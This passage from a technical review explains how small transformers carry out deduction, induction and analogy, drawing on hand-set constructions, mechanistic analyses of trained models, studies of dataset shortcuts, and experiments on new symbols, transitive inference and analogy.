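### Following a tree backwards with one layer

A transformer can write out intermediate steps instead of repeating layers. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) constructs a transformer with one layer and one head that finds the path from a given node in a tree back to its root.

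For example, a tree may have a root 1 that branches into 2 and 3, with 2 branching into 4 and 5. The text lists the links as pairs of parent and child, (1, 2), (1, 3), (2, 4) and (2, 5), in any order. Each pair occupies one position, with the parent in the upper half of the vector and the child in the lower half. The search for the path from 5 to the root starts with 5 in the upper half of the last position. The head compares the upper half of the last position with the lower half of every position. The match is (2, 5), and the model appends a copy of that pair. The last position now has 2 in its upper half, so the next match is (1, 2), which contains the root.

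Because of the softmax, the construction is exact only in the limit as the score for a match grows without bound. The model also appends the output vector itself instead of choosing a token, as a language model would, so a small error in one step carries over to the next.

If each link stands for a rule of the form "if parent, then child", the model performs backward chaining. The steps depend on the goal, since a question about 3 would lead the model along a different path. But each rule has one premise and each conclusion follows from only one rule, so the model never has to choose between alternatives. If 5 had two parents, the head would return the average of the two links.

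The path from the root, 1, to 5 is harder to find, because nothing at 1 indicates whether to continue to 2 or 3. Yang and colleagues add a second head and have the model write the path twice, first from 5 to 1 and then from 1 to 5. Each step includes a direction marker, which the second head switches at the root. The first head then retraces the links the model has written. A path of m links takes 2m steps, all through the same layer.

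### Induction as a step of gradient descent

Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. An attention head can carry out a computation equivalent to gradient descent on the examples in a text while its own weights stay fixed.

Suppose the text gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and asks what goes with 3. If the rule has the form y = wx, the task is to find w. Let w start at 0, and let the error be half the sum of the squared differences between wx and y. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.2 gives

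w = 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2

so the prediction for 3 is 2 × 3 = 6. Bringing the 3 inside the brackets gives the same result:

0.2 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 6

This second form is an attention head without a softmax. The query is 3, the keys are 1 and 2, and their products with the query are 3 and 6. Multiplying these products by the step size gives weights of 0.6 and 1.2 on the values, which are the labels 2 and 4. By summing the weighted labels, the head applies a rule to a new case and gets 6, a number that appears nowhere in the text. The head never computes the slope 2 as a separate number, so a probe for the slope might find nothing, even though the prediction agrees with it.

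*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proves that a layer of linear attention can reproduce a step of gradient descent in the general case, where the inputs and labels are vectors. According to *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023), a single layer of linear attention can do no better than this on randomly generated linear problems.

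One step of gradient descent is often not enough. It works in the example because the step size, 1 divided by the sum of the squared inputs (1² + 2²), is the only one that takes w from 0 to the right slope in one step. Given the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 6), the same head would reach a slope of 4 and predict 12 for an input of 3, although the text gives the answer as 6. Von Oswald and colleagues found that training sets the step size to suit the average problem. Models with several layers also learned to transform the inputs between steps, which let them reach a good fit faster than plain gradient descent.

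The softmax is a bigger obstacle because a softmax head can only average. If the labels are 2 and 4, it must return something between them, and later layers would have to do the rest of the computation. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) criticises the gradient-descent account for departing from the attention used in practical models, and for assuming that each token already contains both an input and its label. Von Oswald and colleagues partly answer the second criticism with experiments that put inputs and labels in separate tokens, where trained models first combined the two. They expected their account to explain only a limited part of how transformers learn from examples.

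The two examples fit both y = 2x and y = 2ˣ, which give 6 and 8 respectively for an input of 3. The head outputs 6 because its weights allow only straight lines through zero. An MLP placed before the head can allow more rules by computing other features of the input, such as its square. In each case the weights fix the available rules in advance, and the examples only select among them.

### Attention as binding and unbinding

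A head without a softmax can also be described as a memory for structures. It multiplies each value by the dot product of its key and the query and adds up the results. It could equally well combine each key with its value first, add up these combinations and apply the query at the end:

Σⱼ vⱼ(kⱼ · q) = (Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ) q

The term vⱼkⱼᵀ is a table containing the product of every number in the value with every number in the key. Tensor product representations, which Smolensky introduced in 1990, store structures this way. Each table binds a role to its filler, and the sum of the tables represents the whole structure.

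Vector symbolic architectures do the same with vectors of a fixed length. Suppose that every vector is a long random list of 1s and −1s, and that binding means multiplying two vectors number by number. "John loves Mary" then becomes

lover × John + loved × Mary

To find the lover, the system multiplies the sum by the vector for "lover". Each number in that vector times itself is 1, so the first term becomes John. The second becomes lover × loved × Mary, which resembles none of the known vectors and acts as noise. The system then compares the result with the known vectors and picks the closest, which is John. "Mary loves John" uses the same four vectors but has a different sum, so the representation distinguishes it from "John loves Mary".

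Dhayalkar interprets softmax attention as an approximate form of this unbinding. The match is loose in one respect, because a vector symbolic architecture binds the role and the filler into a new vector, while a softmax head keeps the key and the value separate and pairs them only by their shared position.

The analogy does not prove that a model reasons with roles and fillers. Every attention head has keys and values, so the description fits a head that copies commas as well as one that tracks who loves whom. Binding is also only one part of an inference. To get from "John loves Mary" to "someone loves Mary", a system needs a rule that "someone" may replace a name, and the algebra does not include that rule. Dhayalkar lists features of real models that break the analogy, such as heads that perform several functions and layers that mix roles with fillers, and proposes measuring how closely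 a head or layer follows the algebra.

Smolensky and colleagues note that their analysis also holds after a rotation that spreads every variable over the whole vector. The vector then contains the same information, but no single number in it belongs to any one variable, so researchers would need special methods to find the variables. Failing to find separate registers in a trained model would therefore not refute the binding account.

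### The objection that the programmer did the reasoning

The fact that a person chose the weights of these networks does not show that the networks fail to perform inferences. A theorem-proving program derives its theorems even though a programmer wrote it. The hand-set weights are, however, a good reason not to draw conclusions about trained models from these networks. Smolensky and colleagues make the same reservation, stating that their work is about what transformers can compute, not what they can learn.

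The programmer also supplied less than the objection implies. The Horn network's weights contain only a procedure for applying rules whose premises are true. The rules themselves come from the text, as do the template, the tree and the slope. Any reasoner needs some procedure of this kind from the start, because if each step required a further premise to permit it, no reasoner could reach a conclusion.

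In two of these cases, a model can learn the procedure through training. Yang and colleagues proved that gradient descent starting from zero weights approaches the weights of their tree construction, and that the trained model also works on trees it was not trained on. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a layer of linear attention on random linear problems, and its weights came to match their construction. However, both groups made the solution easy to find. Yang and colleagues fixed the value matrices in advance and trained the model on correct paths step by step. Von Oswald and colleagues left out the softmax and, in this experiment, put each input and its label into one token.

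Training was less successful on the template task. Smolensky and colleagues trained three small transformers on it, and the best solved 99.97 per cent of new problems with familiar symbols. But all three solved less than 1 per cent of problems whose symbols had appeared in training only in a simple copying exercise. The hand-set network solved all 1,000 problems of this kind that they gave it.

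## Small transformers trained on deduction

Deduction is useful for studying what transformers learn in training, because a program can generate any number of problems and check every answer. But a model can answer these problems correctly without deducing anything, and this has misled researchers.

### Soft reasoners and shortcuts

In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (2020), Peter Clark, Oyvind Tafjord and Kyle Richardson reported early success in training transformers to decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. According to Vompa and Tammet, this work and a successor gave the first experimental evidence that transformers could act as "soft theorem provers", and the models also handled proofs deeper than those in training.

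In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022), Honghua Zhang and colleagues trained a model that scored almost perfectly on new problems from the generator that had produced its training data, but failed on problems from a different generator that used the same logic. Whether a conclusion follows does not depend on which generator produced the problem, so the model must have relied on something other than the logic.

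One of their generators, Rule-Priority, picks facts, rules and a question at random and then finds the answer by forward chaining. Another, Label-Priority, starts by deciding which statements are true, writes rules that fit, and adds distracting rules. Both leave statistical traces. For example, adding a rule to a Horn problem can create new conclusions but never removes one, so a statement is more likely to follow from many rules than from few. Vompa and Tammet measured how strongly such cues correlate with the answer "provable" (0 means no linear relation, 1 or −1 a perfect one):

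| Cue | Rule-Priority | Label-Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Number of rules that conclude the statement in question | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Number of rules per fact | −0.14 | 0.44 |

A model trained on Rule-Priority problems can do well by counting the rules whose conclusion is the statement in question. This count is almost useless on Label-Priority problems, and the correlation between the number of rules per fact and the correct answer is even reversed there.

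*Deductive Logic in Language Models* (Maltoni and Ferrara, 2026) describes a simpler shortcut in the first version of its data. In each problem, a two-layer model had to decide whether five rules such as "A → B" formed a chain from one letter to another. The generator broke the chain in the negative examples by inserting an extra letter, so the model learned to answer correctly by counting the distinct letters.

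### A model that climbs a tree

High accuracy is therefore weak evidence of deduction, and researchers have to look inside the model. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) does this for a model that finds paths in trees. Each tree has 16 nodes, and no node has more than two children. The input lists the 15 parent-child links in random order, then names the goal (a leaf, or node without children) and the root. The model has to write the path from the root to the goal. As in Yang and colleagues' tree task, each link can stand for a rule with one premise, which makes the path a chain of deductions.

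The model has 1.2 million parameters and six layers, each with one attention head. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the complete path correctly for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees. Memorisation cannot explain this, because the training set contained only a tiny fraction of the possible trees.

The first step down from the root is often the hardest. If the root has two children, the model has to work out which one leads to the goal in a single forward pass, before it writes anything.

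In the first layer, the head copies the parent in each link to the child's position, so one position holds the whole link. It also copies the goal to the last position in the text. Probes trained to read the link from the child's position had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) of 0.11 before this layer and 1.00 after it.

The heads in later layers can act as what Brinkmann and colleagues call deduction heads. A deduction head completes the pattern

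[A][B] ... [B] → [A]

When the last position holds B, the head finds the link whose child is B and fetches the parent, A. An induction head works in the opposite direction, from [A] to [B]. A deduction head performs the same kind of lookup that found Ben's map, with the current node as the query, the child in each link as the key and the parent as the value. The next layer then uses the fetched parent as its query. Suppose the root is 3, the goal is 9, and the path is 3 → 7 → 12 → 5 → 9:

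| Layer | Link found | Path held at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 9 |
| 2 | 5 → 9 | 5 → 9 |
| 3 | 12 → 5 | 12 → 5 → 9 |
| 4 | 7 → 12 | 7 → 12 → 5 → 9 |
| 5 | 3 → 7 | 3 → 7 → 12 → 5 → 9 |

The model then outputs 7. A model with L layers can move up at most L − 1 links this way, so this one can move up five. The procedure is backward chaining and therefore goal-directed.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account with causal scrubbing, a stricter form of activation patching. They hypothesised that the head in layer ℓ writes the node ℓ − 1 links above the goal. If that is all it contributes, its output could equally well come from another tree that has the same node at that height. They made such replacements and calculated how much of the model's performance survived:

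(loss after replacement − loss of guessing) / (loss of the intact model − loss of guessing)

Loss measures the error that training reduces. A score of 1 means the replacement did no harm, and 0 means the model became no better than guessing. For paths of up to five links, the score was close to 1. On longer paths, the heads in the first four layers still behaved much as predicted, but those in the last two layers did not. Replacing the outputs of heads in the last two layers made the model give high probability to wrong answers.

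### What the model does on longer paths

When the goal is more than five links away, the model combines paths that it has computed in parallel. It stores these paths at what Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens, which are positions, such as commas, that hold nothing else useful. At each of these positions, the model climbs from some node. For example, if the model has climbed from the goal to node 12 at the last position, and a comma's position holds the path from 12 up to 3, the last layers can join the two paths.

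A probe recovered these stretches from the register tokens after the fourth layer with an F1 score of 0.93. To test whether the model uses them, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the register tokens' activations with activations from other trees. This had no effect for paths of up to four links, very little for paths of five, and a large effect for longer paths.

The model computes these stretches before the goal appears in the text, and each register token usually starts from the same node regardless of the tree. Like the doubling method for joining known links, this part of the procedure is not goal-directed.

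The heads in the last two layers also apply a heuristic for choosing the next node. They attend to every link except those that start at the current node. Each link they attend to lowers the score of its child and raises the score of its parent. The score of a leaf falls, because a leaf is never a parent. For most other nodes, the two effects roughly cancel out. But the score of a child of the current node is not lowered, because the heads don't attend to the link that leads to it, so its score rises if it has children of its own.

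The model therefore favours children that are not leaves. This heuristic does not check whether the chosen child leads to the goal. It works well on long paths because they leave few of the 16 nodes for side branches, so the wrong child is often a leaf.

Brinkmann and colleagues repeated the causal scrubbing without altering what the last two heads read from the links and register tokens. The model then kept most of its performance on paths of all lengths. This shows where the rest of the computation happens, but it is a weaker test than the first because it doesn't check any prediction about what the exempted parts contain. The analysis also covers only one trained model and only texts that list the links from the leaves upwards.

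Maltoni and Ferrara trained a model of the same design, which got 99.9 per cent of complete paths right. They also found a flaw in the published trees, where a child off the main path always had a higher number than its parent. They argue that this does not affect the findings about backward chaining, which their own analysis confirmed. But they write in one place that they removed the flaw and in another that the experiment used the published data, so their replication may have had the same flaw.

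The flaw raised accuracy in another version of the task, in which Maltoni and Ferrara cut one link in each tree and trained the model to answer only whether the goal could still be reached from the root. The model was right 80 to 90 per cent of the time on the flawed trees, but only 50 to 60 per cent of the time on corrected trees, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

### Reasoning across layers and across text

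Maltoni and Ferrara distinguish vertical reasoning, which happens across the layers before the model writes anything, from horizontal reasoning, in which the model writes and builds on intermediate steps. The tree model's search for the first node is vertical. Their chain task shows how much less a model needs for horizontal reasoning.

In the corrected version of that task, a chain can have one to five links. Given the rules

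K → F, C → D, B → C, A → B, D → E

and the question whether A leads to E, the model writes "A → B, B → C, C → D, D → E" and then a 1 for yes. A network with two layers, one head per layer and no MLPs learned this from 3,072 examples and was right on nearly all of 1,024 new ones. Only about a fifth of the training runs got this far within 250 passes through the data. More than 400 billion different problems are possible, so memorisation would not have helped.

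The trained network repeats two lookups. After writing "A →", it finds the rule that starts with A and copies its conclusion, B. After the comma that follows, it finds the rule that starts with B and copies the B to begin the next step. To choose its final answer, it checks whether the last letter of the question appears among the conclusions it has written. On 4,096 new problems, the second layer's head gave on average more than 99 per cent of its attention to the expected rule in both lookups. Maltoni and Ferrara observed the network without intervening, so their evidence that it depends on these lookups is less direct than evidence from causal scrubbing. Still, a network this small has few other ways to pass the information along.

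In one training run, the network learned to write the whole chain before it learned to use the chain to reach an answer. For a time, it wrote every chain correctly but got only 54.7 per cent of its final yes-or-no answers right.

Writing out steps helps only if each step is easy to work out from the ones before it. The two-layer network reached only 54 per cent on paths from the root to a leaf, because choosing the right branch requires looking ahead. When Maltoni and Ferrara had the network write the path from the leaf to the root instead, it reached 99.7 per cent after two passes through the data.

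They also trained a larger model, with six layers of eight heads, to answer the chain questions with only a yes or no. Six layers should be enough for chains of five rules. But even with 150,000 examples, the model memorised the training data and did no better than guessing on new problems.

The tree model learned vertical reasoning even though the paths in its training data run from the root and do not show how to search back from the goal. Maltoni and Ferrara suggest that this was possible because the paths work as a curriculum. The last nodes of a path are easy to predict because they are close to the goal, and some paths are short. Early in training, the model was much more accurate on these cases. It could then extend what it had learned to nodes further from the goal.

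### Rules with several premises

A link in a tree has only one premise, so these models never have to check that two premises are both true. Vompa and Tammet trained transformers on Horn clauses with one to three premises. The training problems came from the Rule-Priority generator, contained up to 30 statements and had a logical depth of up to 6, meaning that they needed up to six rounds of forward chaining. The tests included Label-Priority problems and went up to 60 statements and a depth of 12.

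To make shortcuts less useful, they balanced the number of provable and unprovable problems at every depth. An unprovable problem has no proof to measure, so they defined its depth as the number of rounds until forward chaining produced nothing new. Earlier work had used the depth of a backward search, which left most unprovable problems shallow by the forward measure, so depth gave a clue to the answer.

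They also paired each problem with a nearly identical one that had the opposite answer. For example, to make an unprovable statement provable, they added a rule that completed a proof and deleted another rule with the same conclusion, which kept the counts the same. In the combined data, the correlation between the number of rules and the answer fell from 0.28 to 0.02. The correlation between the number of rules that conclude the statement and the answer fell from 0.49 to 0.13, so that number was still a weak cue.

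Vompa and Tammet also let all positions within the problem attend to each other, so that the model could use facts stated later in the text when processing a rule. Output positions could still attend only to earlier positions. They trained the model to produce two outputs for each problem, a direct answer and a written derivation. The same weights produced both, but neither output could attend to the other.

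In eight-layer models, joint training raised the accuracy of direct answers by an average of 18.9 percentage points on Label-Priority problems with up to 30 statements and a depth of up to 6. Attention in both directions added 8.4 points. The near-twins added 7.1 points in models with joint training but lowered accuracy on Rule-Priority problems by 27.5 points in models without it. Vompa and Tammet suggest that removing shortcuts leaves a model that depends on them with little to learn from.

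The next table shows how accuracy on the Label-Priority problems changed when they added layers to models with all of these changes:

| Layers | Direct, depth up to 6 | Written steps, depth up to 6 | Direct, depth 7 to 12 | Written steps, depth 7 to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7% | 97.4% | 62.7% | 87.1% |
| 16 | 96.6% | 98.7% | 60.3% | 83.5% |
| 32 | 99.6% | 99.8% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 81.8% | 98.3% |
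| 128 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 93.2% | 98.3% |

Vompa and Tammet considered the gap closed when direct answers came within one percentage point of written derivations at every depth and stayed there in all larger models. This took 48 layers for the problems in the table with a depth of up to 6, and between 8 and 64 layers for other generators and problem sizes. Beyond depth 6, the gap closed in only one of six conditions, Rule-Priority problems with up to 60 statements. It closed there only at 128 layers, where written derivations led to the right answer in just 81 per cent of cases.

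Adding layers helped only with joint training. Without it, a 32-layer model scored 61.6 per cent on the easier problems in the table, below the 65.6 per cent of an eight-layer model. Horn deduction is P-complete, so no fixed number of layers is likely to be enough for every problem. But the hand-set Horn network completed one round of forward chaining per layer, so six rounds should need far fewer than 48 layers.

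The models in the table have no MLPs, whereas the hand-set network used them to test whether all the premises of a rule were true. The softmax and the rescaling between layers are also non-linear and presumably perform this test instead. Adding MLPs to the eight-layer models did not consistently help. In a looped model that ran a single layer eight times, MLPs raised accuracy on the easier problems from 85.9 to 95.9 per cent, compared with 89.1 per cent for an eight-layer model with MLPs. A loop suits forward chaining because every round applies the same operation.

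### Evidence of forward chaining

If the models use forward chaining, they should mark intermediate conclusions as proved. Vompa and Tammet looked for such marks with a probe that needs no training on labelled examples. They rotated each layer's activations to match those of the final layer as closely as possible, and applied the directions that the model uses to output "provable" or "unprovable". They did this at every position in the problem, not only for the statement the model was asked about. The probe identified provable intermediate statements more reliably in models with more layers.

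The number of layers the eight-layer model needed to reach its answer suggests that it used two different methods. When every rule had one premise, the probe's prediction for the queried statement settled after about log₂(depth) layers, or three layers for a depth of 6. This fits a model that joins rules into longer ones. When each rule had three premises, the prediction took about as many layers to settle as the depth, which fits forward chaining.

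Vompa and Tammet describe these conclusions as interpretations. They did not intervene on the marks, so the probe does not show whether the model uses them. Neither method explains all the results. Forward chaining should not need so many layers, while joining rules skips the intermediate statements and would not mark them as proved. Vompa and Tammet suggest that the model may use a mixture of both. They also doubt that more flexible causal analysis would show which algorithm the model uses, because it can match almost any algorithm to almost any network.

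### Joining facts from separate texts

In all these experiments, the text supplies the rules. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (Yin and Wang, 2025) instead studies rules that a model has to learn from separate training texts. The rules connect the values of letters, so one text might show that B is always A plus 1, and another that C is always B plus 2. The texts also contain irrelevant letters with random values. No training text contains the complete chain, but the model has to produce it in the test, for instance A = 100, B = 101, C = 103.

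Transformers with three layers and three heads per layer almost always failed when given only the start of a new chain. They could calculate the next value when given the next letter, but they did not produce the letters in the right order. Their accuracy rose sharply when the text included one example of the complete chain with different starting values. Further examples brought no improvement or made results slightly worse.

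Yin and Wang attribute this to two kinds of heads. Induction heads copy the order of the letters from the example, while other heads find the value that each new value depends on. The model combines rules that it never saw together, but it takes their order from the example. The training texts also had to cover enough of the chain at once. Accuracy rose markedly when the pieces in training were at least 0.3 times as long as the full chain, or three letters for a chain of ten. Models needed at least two layers and two heads.

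Training can therefore produce a working deduction procedure, including one that searches backwards from the goal. In these experiments, it did so when the training data contained paths or derivations as well as final answers. The procedures became unreliable at greater depths, where the tree model fell back on a heuristic. Large language models do not necessarily learn the same procedures from ordinary text. Vompa and Tammet also tested several open language models with about 30 billion parameters, without training them on the task. On Label-Priority problems with a depth of 2 or more, the models' direct answers were no better than guessing, although Qwen 3 was right more than 90 per cent of the time when it wrote out its steps.

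## Small transformers trained on induction and analogy

An induction or an analogy can be reasonable and still turn out wrong, so researchers who train models on these inferences have to decide in advance which answers count as correct. They also have to rule out copying, because an induction head can continue a text correctly without inferring any rule. To separate inference from copying and memory, researchers withhold something from the training data:

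- Symbols. A model cannot have memorised anything about a name that it first meets in the test, though it may still copy the name from the text.
- Relations. The researcher leaves out some facts that link one item to another, and the model has to derive them from other facts.
- Pairings. The model knows both items but has never seen them compared, so it has no earlier comparison to copy.

It also matters whether the inference happens during training or in a forward pass. In-weights learning extracts a rule from many training texts and stores it in the weights. In in-context learning, the model generalises from examples in the text it is processing, while its weights stay fixed.

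### Symbols absent from training

In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) used templates, which are strings with placeholders, to test models on new symbols. In the simplest task, the template αα has the label +1 and αβ has the label −1, where α and β stand for any two different symbols. A model might be trained on AA, BB, AB and BA, and then asked to label CC and CD.

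They proved that a fully connected network, which has no attention, cannot learn this with standard training methods, however much data it gets. Such a network in effect compares two strings by the symbols they share at the same positions. CC shares no symbols with AA or AB, so it is equally similar to both. Attention compares positions within one string, so it can detect whether the two symbols match, as in AA and CC, or differ, as in AB and CD, whichever symbols they are.

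For transformers they proved a positive result. It covers any finite set of templates in which no string fits two templates. With high probability, the error on a string of new symbols is at most

C√(log(1/δ) / n) + C√(1/ρ)

Here n is the number of training examples, δ is a chosen probability of failure, C is a constant that depends on the task, and ρ measures how varied the symbols are. If every example contains two different letters drawn evenly from an alphabet of 26, each letter appears on average in 2 of every 26 examples, and ρ is 26/2 = 13. Adding examples with the same 26 letters shrinks only the first term, and halving the second term requires four times as many letters.

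The proof assumes a one-layer transformer whose width tends to infinity. Training changes only the last layer, and the other weights keep their random starting values. The random attention heads therefore already compare positions, and the last layer only has to learn to use the comparison. The proof does not establish how much data an ordinary model needs when training changes all its weights. In the experiments, even a task with two templates took a very large number of examples.

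The result also covers only tasks in which the answer is a number. When the model has to output a new symbol, even copying a single symbol from the input is difficult. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that in an attention layer with very long vectors, early training reduces the error on familiar symbols but not on new ones. Each example changes the weights mainly along the directions of the symbols it contains, and a new symbol's vector is almost at right angles to all of these. The proof covers only the start of training, but Smolensky and colleagues' trained transformers failed in a similar way on templates filled with symbols that had previously appeared only in a copying exercise.

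The copying problem can be fixed by adding one trainable number to each head, which lets the head pass on a vector unchanged. A second number per head makes matching symbols easier to detect, which reduced the data needed on several template tasks by about a factor of ten. Boix-Adserà and colleagues also added both numbers to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and trained it on Wikipedia text. The 288 extra parameters, in a model of 117 million, lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 64.00 to 60.46 on a small dataset and from 16.83 to 16.40 on a larger one.

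In all the template tasks, the induction happens during training, when the model learns the templates. The test strings fit the same templates but contain new symbols, so success shows that the model can apply a learned relation to new symbols, not that it can infer a new relation from a text.

### Inferring an order from neighbouring pairs

If Ann is taller than Bea and Bea is taller than Cleo, then Ann is taller than Cleo. Psychologists call this transitive inference, and it is a deduction for anyone who knows that "taller than" is transitive. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (Geerts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) turned it into a test of induction by training models only on pairs of neighbouring items in a ranking. A model can fit this data equally well by learning the whole order or by learning only the neighbouring pairs and guessing on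 all others, so its answers on non-neighbouring pairs show which it learned.

Each ranking had seven items, A to G, which were images of handwritten characters. A transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each, and no MLPs, received a pair of items and had to output +1 if the first ranked higher and −1 otherwise. Seven items form 21 pairs, of which 6 are neighbours. Another 9 include A or G, and a model can judge these without knowing the full order, because A always ranks higher and G always ranks lower. The remaining 6 pairs, such as B and D, test whether the model can judge pairs that require knowing the order.

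Geerts and colleagues compared four kinds of training:

| Training | Training steps | Non-neighbouring pairs without A or G | Accuracy rises with distance in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed ranking, stored in the weights | 14,000 | Above chance | Yes |
| New ranking in every text, questions about neighbours only | 40,000 | At chance | No |
| New ranking in every text, questions about all pairs | 40,000 | Above chance | No |
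| Regression problems, no rankings | 50,000 | Above chance | Yes |

In the first condition, the text before the question contained only random pairs with random labels, so the model had to rely on its weights. Along the direction in which its final activations varied most, the model arranged the pairs by their distance in the ranking, with the sign showing which item was higher. This direction accounted for about 41 per cent of the variance in those activations. People and monkeys also judge distant pairs more accurately than close ones.

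In the second condition, the text listed all neighbouring pairs in both orders with their labels, and the question repeated one of them. After about 12,000 steps, accuracy on these questions rose suddenly. At the same time, heads in the second layer began to attend to the listed pair that matched the question, while heads in the first layer attended to the previous token. Together they form a match-and-copy circuit, which finds the pair in the text and copies its label. The circuit has no label to copy for B and D because the text does not list that pair.

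Geerts and colleagues tested the circuit by ablation. Removing any one of the second layer's heads did little harm, except for one head that hardly took part in the matching. When they kept that head and just one other, the model performed better the more strongly the other head attended to the matching pair. This is causal evidence that the matching heads produce the answers about neighbours. Adding MLPs did not help the model with indirect pairs, but training on questions about all pairs did. The architecture can therefore carry out transitive inference in context, but it does not learn to do so from training on neighbours alone.

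The fourth condition is the most surprising, because the model had never seen a ranking. Each of its training texts listed 12 inputs with outputs computed by a linear rule plus some noise, and every text had a new rule. The model then received rankings in the same format, without further training. It judged indirect pairs correctly more often than chance. Geerts and colleagues found no match-and-copy circuit, and attention was spread over many positions and heads. The main direction of variation, which accounted for about 72 per cent of the variance, again ordered the pairs by distance.

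A linear rule suits this task because it can give each item a score and compare two items by subtracting their scores. The scores 3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 and −3 for A to G reproduce every neighbouring comparison with a difference of 1. They also put B ahead of D by 2 and ahead of F by 4, so distant pairs are easier to tell apart when the scores are noisy. Attention can carry out steps of gradient descent on examples in a text, but one step from scores of zero would change only the scores of A and G, because every other item wins against one neighbour and loses to the other. The model must therefore do more than that, and the diffuse attention does not show what. The difference between the conditions persisted across ten runs with different random starts.

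Geerts and colleagues also gave large language models rankings of 20 items and allowed only yes-or-no answers. Six of the seven models, all but the smallest, did better when asked to imagine the items on a number line than when asked to imagine a circle. The advantage was largest when the ranking contradicted real-world knowledge, for instance by placing goldfish above whales. This fits the idea that a linear scale helps, but the difference may partly arise because a circle misrepresents a ranking and makes the models do worse. Geerts and colleagues did not examine the models' activations in these tests.

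### Training that stays within a few coordinates

Match-and-copy circuits are also the main subject of Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*. They study how such circuits form during training, in what they call block-list tasks. The text is a list of short blocks of tokens, and the model has to complete the last block. Three examples show the range:

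- In associative recall, the text "a b, g h, a" continues with b.
- In k-hop induction, the model follows a chain of k pairs. With two hops, "a b, b c, a" continues with c.
- In the n-gram task, the model finds an earlier occurrence of several tokens in a row and copies what came next.

Musat and colleagues use "inductive" to mean the ability to find patterns in the text instead of relying on memorised ones. In the tasks, this means finding and copying tokens. None of them requires inferring a general rule from examples, and following a chain of pairs is closer to deduction from rules with one premise.

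The main result is that training on these tasks can stay within a small set of weight settings. In a model with two layers, one head per layer and no MLPs, 28 numbers describe this set. The first head can look for the same token, that token's memorised partner, the same position or the previous position, which gives 4 numbers. The second head can make the same four comparisons, and its query and key can each use either the original vector or the first head's output, which adds 4 × 2 × 2 = 16. The output layer can return a token or its memorised partner and can read from any of four combinations of the heads, which adds 2 × 4 = 8.

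If the weights start as a mixture of these operations, they remain one throughout gradient descent. The proof uses a symmetry in the training data.Swapping the tokens consistently, while keeping partners together, leaves the data as a whole unchanged, so the average gradient cannot favour a particular token. A similar argument applies to the positions of the blocks.

Musat and colleagues assume that the vectors for different tokens and positions are at right angles, that each head's value matrices are fixed, and that the gradient is an average over all possible data. They also treat the query and key matrices as one matrix. They prove that weights already in the set stay there during training, but they show only by experiment that training from random weights moves towards it.

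In the two-layer model, training mainly changed four of the 28 numbers. Three make up an induction head, in which the first head attends to the previous token, the second finds the earlier occurrence of the current token, and the output layer returns the token that followed it. The fourth returns the memorised partner of the current token, which is in-weights learning. A model restricted to these four numbers throughout training learned in much the same way as an unrestricted one.

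The model learns the memorised partners first, and this slows the induction head down. Let r be the share of questions about rare tokens, which have no memorised partner, and v the share of the remaining questions in which the text gives a common token an unusual partner. Once the model has memorised the partners, the induction head receives roughly this fraction of its original gradient:

r + (1 − r)v

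With r = 0.1 and v = 0.2, that is 0.28, because the model already answers the other 72 per cent of the questions from memory. Repeating the relevant pair in the text instead increases the gradient. Three occurrences triple it, provided that the text contains many more irrelevant pairs than relevant ones.

This theory helps explain why match-and-copy circuits appear when and where they do. It does not explain how the model trained on regression ordered its items, because all 28 numbers describe lookups rather than a scale on which items have scores.

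### Finding counterparts in another domain

Analogy requires matching one system of relations to another. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe this matching as a functor, a mathematical concept. Their functor pairs each item in one domain with an item in another so that the relations stay the same. For example, planets orbit the sun and electrons orbit the nucleus, so the functor pairs planets with electrons and the sun with the nucleus.

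Their training data has two sets of ten invented items. Every ordered pair in the first set gets a relation label, drawn at random from 10,000, and the corresponding pair in the second set gets the same label. The model learns from three kinds of facts:

- single relations, such as "item 1, relation 57, item 2"
- chains of two relations, such as "item 1, relation 57, relation 802, item 3"
- counterparts, such as "item 1, f, item 11", where the symbol f stands for the functor

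Minegishi and colleagues withheld 10 per cent of the chains and 10 per cent of the counterparts. With ten items in each set, they withheld only one pair of counterparts. Models never learned to find the missing counterpart when there were only 100 relation labels. This suggests that they did not find it by elimination, which is possible in principle but should not depend on the number of labels.

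The labels give more information about which items match than a relation such as "orbits", which holds between many pairs. Ten items form only 90 ordered pairs, so with 10,000 labels available, almost every label used occurs only once in each set. An item and its counterpart appear with the same labels, and hardly any other item does, so the labels almost uniquely identify the item.

A transformer with one layer and one head first memorised the training facts, then learned to complete new chains, and finally found the withheld counterparts. Before this last stage, the vectors of the two sets became aligned. Minegishi and colleagues measured the alignment with the Dirichlet energy, which here is the sum of the squared distances between counterparts:

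E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

The energy fell substantially before the model began to find the withheld counterparts. It also depends on the length of the vectors, so it does not measure only structure.

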